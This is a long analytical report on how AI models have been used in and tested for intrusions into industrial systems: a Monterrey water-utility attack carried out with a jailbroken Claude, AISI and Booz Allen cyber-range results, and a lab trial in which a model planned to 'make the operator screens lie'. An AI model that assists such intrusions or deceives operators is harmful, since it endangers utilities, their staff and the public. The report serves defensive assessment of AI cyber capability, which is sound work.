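Accounts of the wider campaign are similarly divided over the AI's role. Check Point calls AI "the operational core of the attack", while Gambit's report, as quoted by Miranda, describes "a hybrid, human-directed operation". Trend Micro introduces the campaign as one of the first in which it saw AI agents carry out attacks from start to finish, but explains on the same page that the operator used the agent mainly as an assistant and interrupted it when it went off course. Gambit also found that the operator broke into several victims' systems by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

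Gambit's figures make the disagreement look smaller. Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity, but the operator sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Both totals are rounded, so the average of five commands per prompt is approximate. A person who steps in that often is still running the operation, even if the model executes most of the commands. The average could hide long stretches in which Claude worked alone, and the survey of the utility may have been one of them.

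There is less evidence about the attempt on the gateway. The conversations that Trend Micro describes cover intrusions up to 4 January, and Dragos dates the utility's compromise only to January, so Trend Micro may not have seen that part of the campaign. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin for the water industry, describes Claude as both recommending the attempts and carrying them out. It does not mention whether the operator approved the recommendation before Claude acted on it.

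It is also unclear how much the operator knew. Miranda credits the operator with intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity and advanced use of AI tools, but also quotes a prompt that asked Claude to "Make a Python or something like that". Dragos writes in one place that the operator "did not demonstrate" meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and in another that the operator "had no meaningful OT knowledge". The first statement is safer, because an operator who knew a lot about these systems but never mentioned them to Claude would have left the same logs.

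### Whether intruders still need specialist knowledge

Dragos concludes that current models give intruders no new industrial capability but make OT more visible to those already inside an office network. It is concerned because far more intruders know how to attack office networks than know anything about control systems. Most of these office-network intruders would never have looked for a gateway, but some will try one if their model points it out. WaterISAC also sees a lower barrier to entry and no new techniques "yet".

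Others draw a much stronger conclusion. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that "threat actors no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge." Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the attackers could not have found their way towards the utility's operational technology without AI. By November, security experts were saying in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that powerful new models were dramatically lowering the barriers to attacking such systems.

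Much of this disagreement depends on which part of an attack people mean. An intruder who wants to disrupt a water supply has to find a route to the control systems, get through it, and then know what to change. Claude supplied the knowledge needed to find a possible route but did not get the intruder through it. The intruder therefore never reached the pump and valve controls, where engineering knowledge would have been necessary. Ben Am's statement fits the search for a route, but the Monterrey case is not evidence that it holds for the other two steps.

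The evidence also does not show that the attackers needed AI to do it. The gateway was on an internal network that they had already entered, and its maker had documented it. Without AI, they probably would not have gone after it, because they were looking for data. The result for the utility might be the same either way, but the distinction affects who is now dangerous. If models mainly direct intruders' attention to such targets, they matter most for intruders who are competent in office networks but not interested in industrial systems, whereas if they replace skill, they matter for novices too.

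The Monterrey intrusion is also weak support for the other half of Dragos's position, that models add no new industrial capability. Claude did not get past the gateway, so the intrusion did not test what it could do with a control system. Dragos reasonably bases the claim on its wider investigations of real attacks, but those cover what intruders have done with models so far, which may be less than models can do.

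### One case, reported by a company that sells the remedy

Dragos concludes from the case that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners also need the kind of monitoring it sells. The events at the gateway are weak support for this, because the intruder could not get past the login, an ordinary preventive measure. Trend Micro likewise saw some well-secured organisations hold out because the AI agent could find no way to move further into their networks. Monitoring might well have helped the utility earlier, when the intruder was moving around the office network, but that supports monitoring the office network specifically.

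Some of what Dragos published does not serve its commercial interest. It volunteered that the techniques were familiar and that public discussion had sometimes amplified fear and hype. Its promotional pages are less careful than its analysis. CovertSwarm's *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies* makes a similar complaint about Gambit's account, calling some of the reported wording imprecise marketing language. CovertSwarm is also a security vendor, as is nearly everyone else who has commented.

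A more serious problem is that the case has no baseline. Dragos writes that mapping a network by hand "takes considerably longer" than the few hours Claude needed, and that Claude cut the work of building tools from days or weeks to hours. These are an experienced investigator's estimates, and they may be right. But no one timed a similar operator working on the same network without a model. The case therefore shows that a model helped, but not by how much, so it does not provide a measure of uplift.

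Dragos also does not report how many other machines at the utility Claude rated as important, so it is unclear how selective Claude was. Naming the gateway as one of three would be much more selective than naming it as one of sixty, which would mostly show that Claude left nothing out and would still have required the operator to choose. The models did produce a lot of output. GPT-4.1 alone wrote 2,597 reports, more than eight for each server. It is also unclear whether any of the other victims had industrial equipment that Claude missed.

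The publicly known intruders may not be typical either. Gambit and Trend Micro could both read this operator's conversations because the operator failed to secure them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar carelessness behind a later campaign that affected municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, though it does not describe a model picking out industrial equipment there. Intruders who protect their logs are harder to study. They may also be more skilled and might have less need for a model to explain what a gateway is.

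Finally, the case is old by the standards of the field, because the operator used models available in January 2026, about eight months before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cyber capability. Claude's work in Monterrey is a reasonable minimum for what an intruder can now expect from a leading model that agrees to help. Claude's failure at the login is a much poorer guide to what a newer model would fail to do.

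## Attacks on machinery with and without engineering knowledge

If Claude had got through the gateway in Monterrey, the intruder would still have needed engineering knowledge to disrupt the city's water. If few attackers have that knowledge, a model that points them to the right machine may only lead them to one they can't use. Publicly reported attacks on industrial equipment differ widely in how well the attacker understood the process, and comparing them gives some idea of how much protection attackers' lack of knowledge provides.

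### Three attempts at sabotage

In May 2026 an Israeli food producer called in refrigeration engineers because its cold rooms were warming up. The engineers expected a mechanical fault but, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login to keep them out. The intruder had only altered settings on the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, and the engineers had it running again that night. The intruder had erased the controller's configuration on the newer system and set the equipment to run in a way that destroyed three compressors, and repairs took days.

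Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it considers a front for the Iranian state. No malware ran on the controllers. The intruder used the equipment's own controls and, in Cooling Post's words, "an understanding of thermodynamics". That reading is reasonable, but it infers the intruder's knowledge largely from the result. Someone who changed every setting they could might also have wrecked a compressor by luck, and erasing a configuration takes no engineering knowledge.

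In April 2026, the security firm Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. ZionSiphon never caused harm because an error in its check for a suitable target makes it delete itself. Darktrace thought a working version could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that some of the code was only partly functional and that the malware was probably still in development.

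Dragos's *ZionSiphon* disputes that the malware was ever close to dangerous, calling it a poor attempt at using a language model to write industrial malware. The programs and folders it looks for to recognise a desalination plant do not exist, and Dragos thinks a model probably made them up. Correcting the error would therefore achieve little. The attackers would need months of research into the particular plant, and would probably have to break into it first to collect the information.

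DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* finds that the malware's developers had some understanding of how to disrupt water treatment, but it finds no code that would make the control equipment do it. Dragos competes with Darktrace, so it may have an interest in correcting it. But the invented file names can be checked, and telling customers to ignore a threat is unlikely to help Dragos sell them monitoring.

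Fast16 is much older and took far more expertise to build. SentinelLabs, a security research group, found that its core components date from 2005, five years before the discovery of Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Fast16 tampered with engineering simulations rather than machinery, and the engineers saw nothing wrong. Help Net Security describes it as corrupting the simulations' results, and cites Symantec's finding that it did so only for calculations of the kind used in designing nuclear weapons.

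fast16's developers therefore understood weapons physics well enough to corrupt the software's results selectively. They also seem to have expected their victims to trust those results, which is closer to exploiting a blind spot than anything in the other two cases. Help Net Security does not report what harm followed, so the case is evidence of the developers' knowledge but not of its effects.

### The argument from scarce knowledge

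Help Net Security discusses all three cases in an article on a review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky. The review covers about forty attacks and campaigns from the second quarter of 2026. The article argues that plenty of people want to damage a plant and that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but that knowing which command will cause lasting damage usually takes years of work in the industry. Few attackers have had that time, so most attempts have been only nuisances. If models can supply the missing knowledge, physical damage should become more common.

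Much of this reasoning appears to be the article's own. The Kaspersky researchers it quotes call many modern attempts "either timid, lazy, or clumsy", which could describe a lack of effort or a lack of knowledge. They also warn that industrial firms are putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers may eventually benefit from the information that accumulates there. The article gives no example of this.

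Kaspersky ICS CERT's companion report, *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), puts more weight on the defenders. It lists 163 incidents that victims confirmed, and notes significant increases in both published accounts and victim-confirmed cases of attacks meant to cause physical damage. It explains this mainly by economics, since small utilities with modest budgets can't invest much in security. If that is right, the number of damaging attacks could rise without any attacker learning more engineering.

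Several incidents in the report suggest other reasons why serious damage is rare. When ransomware reached the control system of a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, operators worked by hand for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. In 2025, built-in protection at a Swedish thermal power plant stopped attackers from disrupting it, according to the country's minister for civil defence. It is unclear in both cases whether the attackers understood the process, but the plants had ways to cope even if they did.

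An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 had more effect. The attackers hit the control systems of a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and a steam turbine shut down. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, credits the plant's operators with keeping the disruption short. Their engineering knowledge was a defence here. In its first account of that day's attacks, *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025*, CERT Polska wrote that public reports rarely describe attacks that affect physical equipment as well as office systems. That supports the claim that such attacks are rare, but it doesn't support any particular explanation.

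### Damage that takes little knowledge

The attacks on European supermarkets in the autumn of 2026 do not fit easily with the argument from scarcity. In October attackers interfered with refrigeration at roughly 700 French shops, and no group had claimed responsibility by the middle of the month (Kovacs, 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*). A second wave followed three weeks later (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) reports seven affected countries. Freezers at one Stockholm shop reached 50°C, and a butcher near Antwerp estimated he had lost €15,000 worth of meat.

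In France the attackers made the equipment keep defrosting. They may have known a good deal about the controllers, but they needed no engineering knowledge to predict the effect on the food. Claroty's Preminger, quoted by CTech, likewise counts an incident in which supermarket stock thawed among the "low-hanging fruit" that attackers can reach with simple methods.

The intruder at the Israeli food producer destroyed machinery at one plant, while the supermarket attackers spoiled food across hundreds of sites. Engineering knowledge may affect the kind of damage more than it affects the total cost. How much knowledge an attacker needs depends on the process. Warming a freezer takes almost none, making a desalination plant produce unsafe water takes a lot, and quietly corrupting a weapons simulation takes expertise that very few people have.

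Some attacks require less engineering knowledge because they trigger procedures already built into the target. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT. He needed to understand the radios, and an accomplice supplied some of the details, but he did not need to know how to stop a train safely because the railway's emergency procedure handled that.

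### What AI has added so far

Dragos has also tested whether models can supply the missing knowledge. Jimmy Wylie, who also wrote its ZionSiphon analysis, tried to recreate FrostyGoop, an existing piece of industrial malware, using AI coding assistants including Claude. He presented the results at S4x26, an industrial security conference. IIoT World reports that the assistants sped up the writing but struggled with the specialised languages some industrial devices use to communicate. Someone still had to build a test system, understand the target and design the harmful part for that particular site. IIoT World concludes that AI makes existing methods faster but does not reduce the expertise needed.

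That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Wylie is an expert, so his attempt can't show how much a model would help a novice. He also used assistants available before or early in 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. The website used AI tools to help summarise the conference talks, so its exact wording deserves little weight. The difficulty with industrial languages seems the most likely to disappear, because many of them are documented. A better model would not by itself make up for the lack of a test system.

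General engineering knowledge is different from knowledge of one plant. A model trained on textbooks can explain the principles of refrigeration, but textbooks don't describe the layout of one company's refrigeration system. After the Israeli attack, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel against the plant's drawings before they could rebuild the erased configuration, and the work took days even though they were specialists. ZionSiphon failed partly because its developers lacked this local knowledge. They, or the model they used, guessed what they would find on a plant's computers instead of looking.

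A model could help an intruder gain local knowledge if given the right files. Dragos expects that ZionSiphon's developers would have to steal information from their victim, and a model can read stolen manuals and drawings quickly. Part of the engineering barrier is therefore getting the files, so the barrier is lower for an intruder who is already inside. But drawings can be out of date, and none of the attacks described here is known to have used a model this way.

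*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also predicted uneven benefits. It predicted that machine learning models of an industrial process would reduce advanced attackers' failures but would not make less sophisticated attackers more capable. That technique differs from asking a chatbot, so the prediction may not apply to chatbots. Still, groups that can steal drawings and afford a test system seem best placed to use a model's help with engineering.

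### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

American agencies have since made a stronger claim about expertise. On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), which covers controllers common in manufacturing, energy and water. The agencies write that AI-generated scripts represent an evolution in attackers' capabilities, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools against industrial systems.

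According to the advisory, the agencies observed attackers searching for poorly protected Siemens controllers reachable from the internet and using AI to write scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts could read and change data on the controllers, and the agencies list both actions among the attackers' activities. The agencies inferred from this pattern that the attackers were "likely" learning about their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

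The agencies report no damage and mention injuries, broken equipment and interrupted services only as possible results of unauthorised access. They don't name a culprit, say how many sites were affected or explain how they established that AI wrote the scripts. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the AI contributed. These omissions don't make the warning wrong, since agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources.

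The press report *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) went further than the advisory. It quoted Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, as saying that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He described the observed activity as the first half of an operation and called the second half "cheap". That may be true for a supermarket freezer, but for a chemical plant the second half includes working out which change would cause harm and which would only trip a safety system. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the attackers had managed this.

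Dragos and the agencies disagree less than their wording suggests. AI makes it easier to write a script that can change a value on a controller, as Wylie's test also found. But the script does not show what that value controls, which might be a chlorine dose or the light in a storeroom. The agencies describe attackers reading data from controllers to understand the plants behind them, so access to a controller can also help an attacker gain the engineering knowledge needed to exploit that access. This could take months, which gives defenders time to notice if somebody is monitoring the controllers.

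Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, agrees that AI lowers the barrier to attacks but argues that owners should above all remove the paths attackers use to reach critical systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). The advisory gives similar advice, which works whether a person or a model wrote the attack script.

### Which knowledge a model would have to supply

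Help Net Security argues that a model able to recognise an industrial gateway supplies "exactly the ingredient" that has limited attacks on machinery. Earlier, however, the same article says the scarce ingredient is knowing what will ruin a compressor. In Monterrey, Claude showed that it could recognise assets, but it had no chance to show whether it understood how the city's water supply could fail.

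An attacker can know how to damage machinery without knowing how to find its controller on a network, or vice versa. An attacker trained in refrigeration engineering would know how to destroy a compressor but might be unable to find the right controller on an unfamiliar network. A model that identified it would give him the only knowledge he lacked. An office-network intruder with no industrial experience would still not know how to use the controller after the model identified it. A test that measures only whether a model finds the controller would give the same score in both cases, although the added danger is very different.

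Even an inexperienced intruder may be able to exploit the machine. The ransomware in Minot forced a water plant into manual operation, and disabling a server requires no understanding of water treatment. The intruder could also sell the access to someone who knows more. Pointing an intruder to a machine therefore matters most where crude interference is enough, or where the intruder has or can find an expert partner.

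Knowing what the defenders miss also affects how long an attack goes unnoticed. In an advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners whose contractors have remote access to their controllers may not realise that the equipment is exposed. An attacker who worked this out about a particular plant would have made a knowledge inference, and could expect to go unnoticed there for longer. The attackers in the advisory searched the internet for exposed equipment, which finds controllers whether or not their owners know they are exposed. The advisory does not describe them inferring what the owners had missed.

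Extra time helps an attacker more if they are still learning the process. At the Israeli plant, the damage became obvious once the cold rooms warmed, so the intruder had little time to get the attack right. In a plant where nobody investigates odd readings, a less knowledgeable intruder could try a small change, watch what happened and try again. Blind spots could therefore make up for some missing engineering knowledge, although none of these cases shows an attacker using one to learn a process by trial and error.

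## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and industrial equipment

An AI model's contribution to an intrusion is easier to determine in a test than in a real attack, because testers choose the model and the target, record everything and can repeat the attempt, while investigators have only the files the intruder left behind. Between the summer of 2025 and October 2026, government laboratories and companies tested AI agents on practice networks and industrial equipment. The agents became much better at getting through a network, and by the end of that period they could operate machinery in a laboratory. Whether they can work out what defenders do not understand is still largely untested, because almost none of the test networks had staff whose understanding an agent could judge.

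### Two early tests with human help

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. Emulation reproduces the methods of a known group or incident so that defenders can see what they would have missed, make changes and try again. PNNL estimated that Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

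The researchers had done much of the work beforehand. They built a scaffold (the software that connects a model to tools and turns its answers into actions), wrote some of the tools, and told Claude what to emulate. Claude was reported to act on its own initiative only once, when one of these tools failed and it switched to another known method of doing the same thing. The three-hour figure is an estimate, not a timed comparison with human experts, and it may leave out the time spent building the scaffold.

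Anthropic does not describe anyone defending the plant during the runs. Because the researchers had specified the attacks, Claude had little need for asset recognition. It could have shown weakness inference by choosing a method that would work, but it could not have shown knowledge inference, because a simulated plant has no operators who might misunderstand it. The result is also dated, since Anthropic noted in the same post that Sonnet 4 was no longer one of its frontier models.

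An AI agent competed against people in a contest that Dragos ran from 29 to 31 October 2025. More than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 challenges involving malware, recorded network traffic and other evidence from industrial systems. The Spanish company Alias Robotics entered the agent, CAI, which ran mainly on the company's own security model, alias1. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of the challenges, briefly led in the eighth hour and finished sixth, although the company paused it halfway through. The top three teams each solved 33.

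The paper, which the company's own staff wrote, emphasises that CAI collected its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams. However, CAI was only about 3% faster than the fastest of those teams, which finished about ten minutes later. Throughout the run, people fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it small hints of their own. They also took every official hint, which reduced CAI's score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore describe the run as automated but "not fully autonomous".

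Each challenge was a set question about fixed material, so CAI did not have to choose a target and faced no defender. Asset recognition may have helped it make sense of traffic between unfamiliar devices, and weakness inference may have helped with some of the programs it examined. Knowledge inference seems unlikely to have come up.

In Jimmy Wylie's malware test, AI coding assistants had trouble with specialised industrial languages. In the contest, CAI solved nearly all the challenges, including ones based on recordings of such languages. The two results are compatible, because reading a recording is easier than writing software that communicates with a machine. But unfamiliar formats alone seem unlikely to hold models back for long.

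### Britain's corporate and industrial ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built two cyber ranges to test whether an agent can carry out a long attack without help. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, as an intruder would after stealing a password.

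AISI published results in April 2026, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and again in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | Reported | Corporate range, average steps | Corporate range, completed | Industrial range, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 of 32 | never | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
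| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not given | 3 of 10 attempts | not given |

Mythos Preview failed the industrial range in April because it got stuck in the IT part. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking control systems, because it never reached them. Claude failed at the login in Monterrey, so that case also doesn't show how well it could attack control systems.

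The May result came from a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. It solved the previously unsolved industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. AISI concludes that an assessment of a model can go out of date between versions. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, and the improvement from three to six on the corporate range could easily be chance. The three completions of Cooling Tower do show that the model could finish an industrial attack.

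A failure on these ranges may also depend on how long the agent was allowed to work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, using different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by a roughly equal amount, and the gains did not level off within the amounts tested. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit in April. An attacker with a larger budget might therefore have got the model past the IT section that stopped it.

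AISI told the agents to attack and gave them access to do so. Neither range had defenders or the defensive software that a company would normally have, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agents could have shown both asset recognition and weakness inference, because they had to notice which machine leads further into the network and where it is poorly protected. However, picking out one machine from about 20 is much easier than doing so on a utility's network.

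These tests could hardly have revealed knowledge inference. AISI describes hosts, services and vulnerabilities, but no staff who might have overlooked them. Because no machine on the range is monitored, even an agent that excelled at working out which ones defenders had forgotten would score no higher.

The May result seems to be the latest that AISI has published for Cooling Tower. Models have improved since then, probably by a lot. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimate comes from short, self-contained exercises, with task lengths supplied by human experts. It may not apply to ranges, but it is a good reason to treat a failure from even a few months ago as provisional. However, Epoch AI, a research group,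 judged in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, "improves modestly on cyber benchmarks".

### Open-weight models on the ranges

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot withdraw it or see how people use it, so an intruder who uses one leaves no record of conversations on the developer's servers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

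On the corporate range, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI reports that its other ranges gave broadly consistent results, but it publishes no separate figures for open-weight models on an industrial network. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

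A third Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better within weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint assessment that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the corporate range on average and finished it once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those scores reflect what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

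How far Kimi K3 lags depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, and that gap fits AISI's general estimate. Counting complete runs suggests a shorter gap of about three months, because AISI first reported one by any model in April and an open-weight model completed one about three months later. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for the shorter gap.

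The cost of an attempt also matters, because an intruder can repeat a cheap attempt until one works. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, a success rate of one in ten would be good enough for most criminals if the failed attempts had no consequences. Failures have none on AISI's ranges, but at a real utility one of them might alert somebody.

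### A ranking that supporting software can change

Booz Allen, an American defence and national security technology company, ranks AI models in its Cyber Weapon Index. The first edition, in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covered 18 American and Chinese models. Half of a model's score reflects how far it gets through a seven-stage attack on an office network, ending with administrator control of the whole network. In some runs the model starts with a stolen employee login, and in others it has to break in from outside. The other half of the score reflects its skill at finding flaws in compiled software.

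Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, and Grok 4.5 came second with 49. Mythos took control of the network in every attempt when it had a login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Three others reached the final stage at least once, and 17 of the 18 models got into the network. Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs, so a model could not gain points by exaggerating its success.

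The combined score is a poor guide to which model would make the best intruder. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third, but Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, which ranked below it, got further into the network. The flaw-finding scores are also hard to interpret, because eight models scored zero even though the accompanying text describes models of every kind doing nearly perfectly on the easier of the two tests.

Booz Allen ran the models without tools or a scaffold, to isolate each model's own ability. The only Claude Sonnet model in the ranking, Sonnet 5, came 15th. Booz Allen also gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, the company's term for software that supplies a model with tools, memory and feedback. Sonnet then rivalled Mythos.

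The title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* overstates the result. Booz Allen names only one model that improved with the harness, gives no scores for it, and says it does not yet know what open-weight or Chinese models could do with a good harness. A harness might also have helped Mythos, in which case the top of the ranking would not change. Still, this one case shows that a model's score without a harness can badly understate what an intruder could do with the model.

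This makes the other tests harder to compare. PNNL's three-hour figure depended on a purpose-built scaffold, and CAI is a harness that can run several agents at once. AISI used a simple scaffold for its short tasks and acknowledged that stronger ones would raise the scores.

Supporting software may matter even more for knowledge inference than for breaking in. The hospital auditor found the blind spot by comparing two maintenance plans. An agent might read the equivalent documents hours apart, with thousands of others in between, and without a good memory it would forget the first before reading the second. The operator behind the Monterrey intrusion had already dealt with part of this problem by having Claude keep notes on each victim.

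The 28 October update of the index (Booz Allen, 2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 took first place, gaining full control of the network in every attempt, whether or not it started with a login. Three models now counted as able to complete an attack on their own, up from one. The highest-ranked Chinese model, in seventh place, was GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers. It scored 70 for carrying out an attack, compared with a previous Chinese best of 47 and an American best of 86. Some models refused to attack at all, so a low score in this edition may reflect refusal rather than inability.

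In September, Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete an attack within six months. Two months later, three out of 30 could, so the rest would have to improve much faster for the prediction to come true. The prediction would be easier to meet if Booz Allen counted models equipped with a harness.

The index mainly tests how well models infer weaknesses. The models knew that they had to gain administrator control of the network, and the machines that grant it are standard in office networks, so recognising them takes little insight into a particular organisation. According to Booz Allen, however, Mythos chose its route based on what it found inside the network rather than following a fixed plan. The published method includes neither industrial equipment nor staff.

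### Tests on real industrial equipment

Two tests in the autumn of 2026 used physical devices. In the first, the security company Forescout examined whether Claude could help attack PLCs, the small computers that run pumps and valves. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLC models that water utilities and other industries use. Because Claude was helping a person, the result is closer to evidence of uplift than to evidence of what an agent can do alone. The test hardly measured asset recognition, since the controllers were themselves its subject. It did bear on weakness inference, because developing an attack strategy requires judging how a device is protected. The test did not involve the people who would defend the controllers in a real plant.

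The second test is the most relevant to the IT/OT boundary. Booz Allen built a small imitation of a factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layers like those of a working factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that leading AI models, which it does not name, achieved all eight of the company's objectives. For the last objective, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the same trial as eight scenarios.

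In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen's staff had told the models where each section of the network began and ended, but had given them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action.

The eight-out-of-eight result is less informative than it appears. Pogorelec describes a controller that at first rejected a command to stop, and a run in which a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor. It is unclear how many attempts the eight successes took, so nobody can compare them with AISI's three out of ten. The models also relied heavily on default passwords, which are common in real plants, but Booz Allen chose how many to include in the test.

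A model in the laboratory discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 control devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. It had worked out what depended on the gateway, and there is no sign that Claude did this for the gateway in Monterrey. Working out these dependencies is a stronger form of asset recognition, because they would have been different in another factory.

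In the same scenario, the model's first attempt to alter the operators' screens had no visible effect. It worked out that it had changed the wrong copy, tried again and took over the display in the control room. It also noted that it could send commands to the controllers and meanwhile "make the operator screens lie". The model was reasoning about what the operators would believe, but it was planning to create a false belief rather than detecting an existing gap in their understanding.

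Another model came closer to finding a blind spot. It detected that a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, was sending the same request every second and getting no answer. The model flagged the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an attacker might exploit the missing reply. In a real factory, an unanswered request could well mean that someone had removed a piece of equipment years earlier and nobody had noticed that the relay was still sending requests to it. A model that drew this conclusion and supported it with evidence from the site would have found a blind spot.

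The model apparently identified the weakness and went no further. Even if it had concluded that nobody had noticed the weakness, that claim would not have been meaningfully true or false, because the laboratory had no maintenance team that could have overlooked it. Booz Allen's decision to withhold documents made the models' success at finding their way around more impressive, but it limited the test in a similar way by removing the maintenance plans, staff lists and purchase records from which a model could have inferred what people knew.

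The trial also does not show how much engineering knowledge the models had. A model could recognise a relay as critical to safety from general textbook knowledge of electrical equipment. A model with control of a robotic arm could move it without knowing how the movement would affect a production line. Pogorelec does not describe any model predicting how a change would affect the whole process, as the intruder who wrecked the Israeli refrigeration compressors may have done.

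Her overall judgment is close to the one Dragos reached about Monterrey. The models mostly used the devices' own functions, as a skilled engineer might, and their contribution was to do in a single run what would take several specialists days. Like PNNL's estimate, this compares a measured time with an assumed one. The difference between 16 minutes and several days is so large that it would remain even if the assumption were poor, though the 16 minutes cover only one part of an attack.

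### What changes when someone is defending

Booz Allen's factory had firewalls, separated network sections, and security software on individual machines. These automatic defences slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found a way around them. At a real plant, an alert is supposed to reach a person who can disconnect something, and 16 minutes would leave that person very little time. It might be enough if they were already at the controls and understood the alert.

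Booz Allen says the office network in the Cyber Weapon Index was also defended. The company describes sensors that recorded the attacks and helped it score them, but it doesn't mention anyone or anything that tried to stop them. Roughly two-thirds of the models could reliably get into this network from outside. This result doesn't show how many could have done so against a security team that was reading the sensors.

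AISI's ranges did not penalise agents for making noise, which is an important limitation. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The best of them completed a little more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. Newer models may be quieter, but AISI's results cannot establish whether they are.

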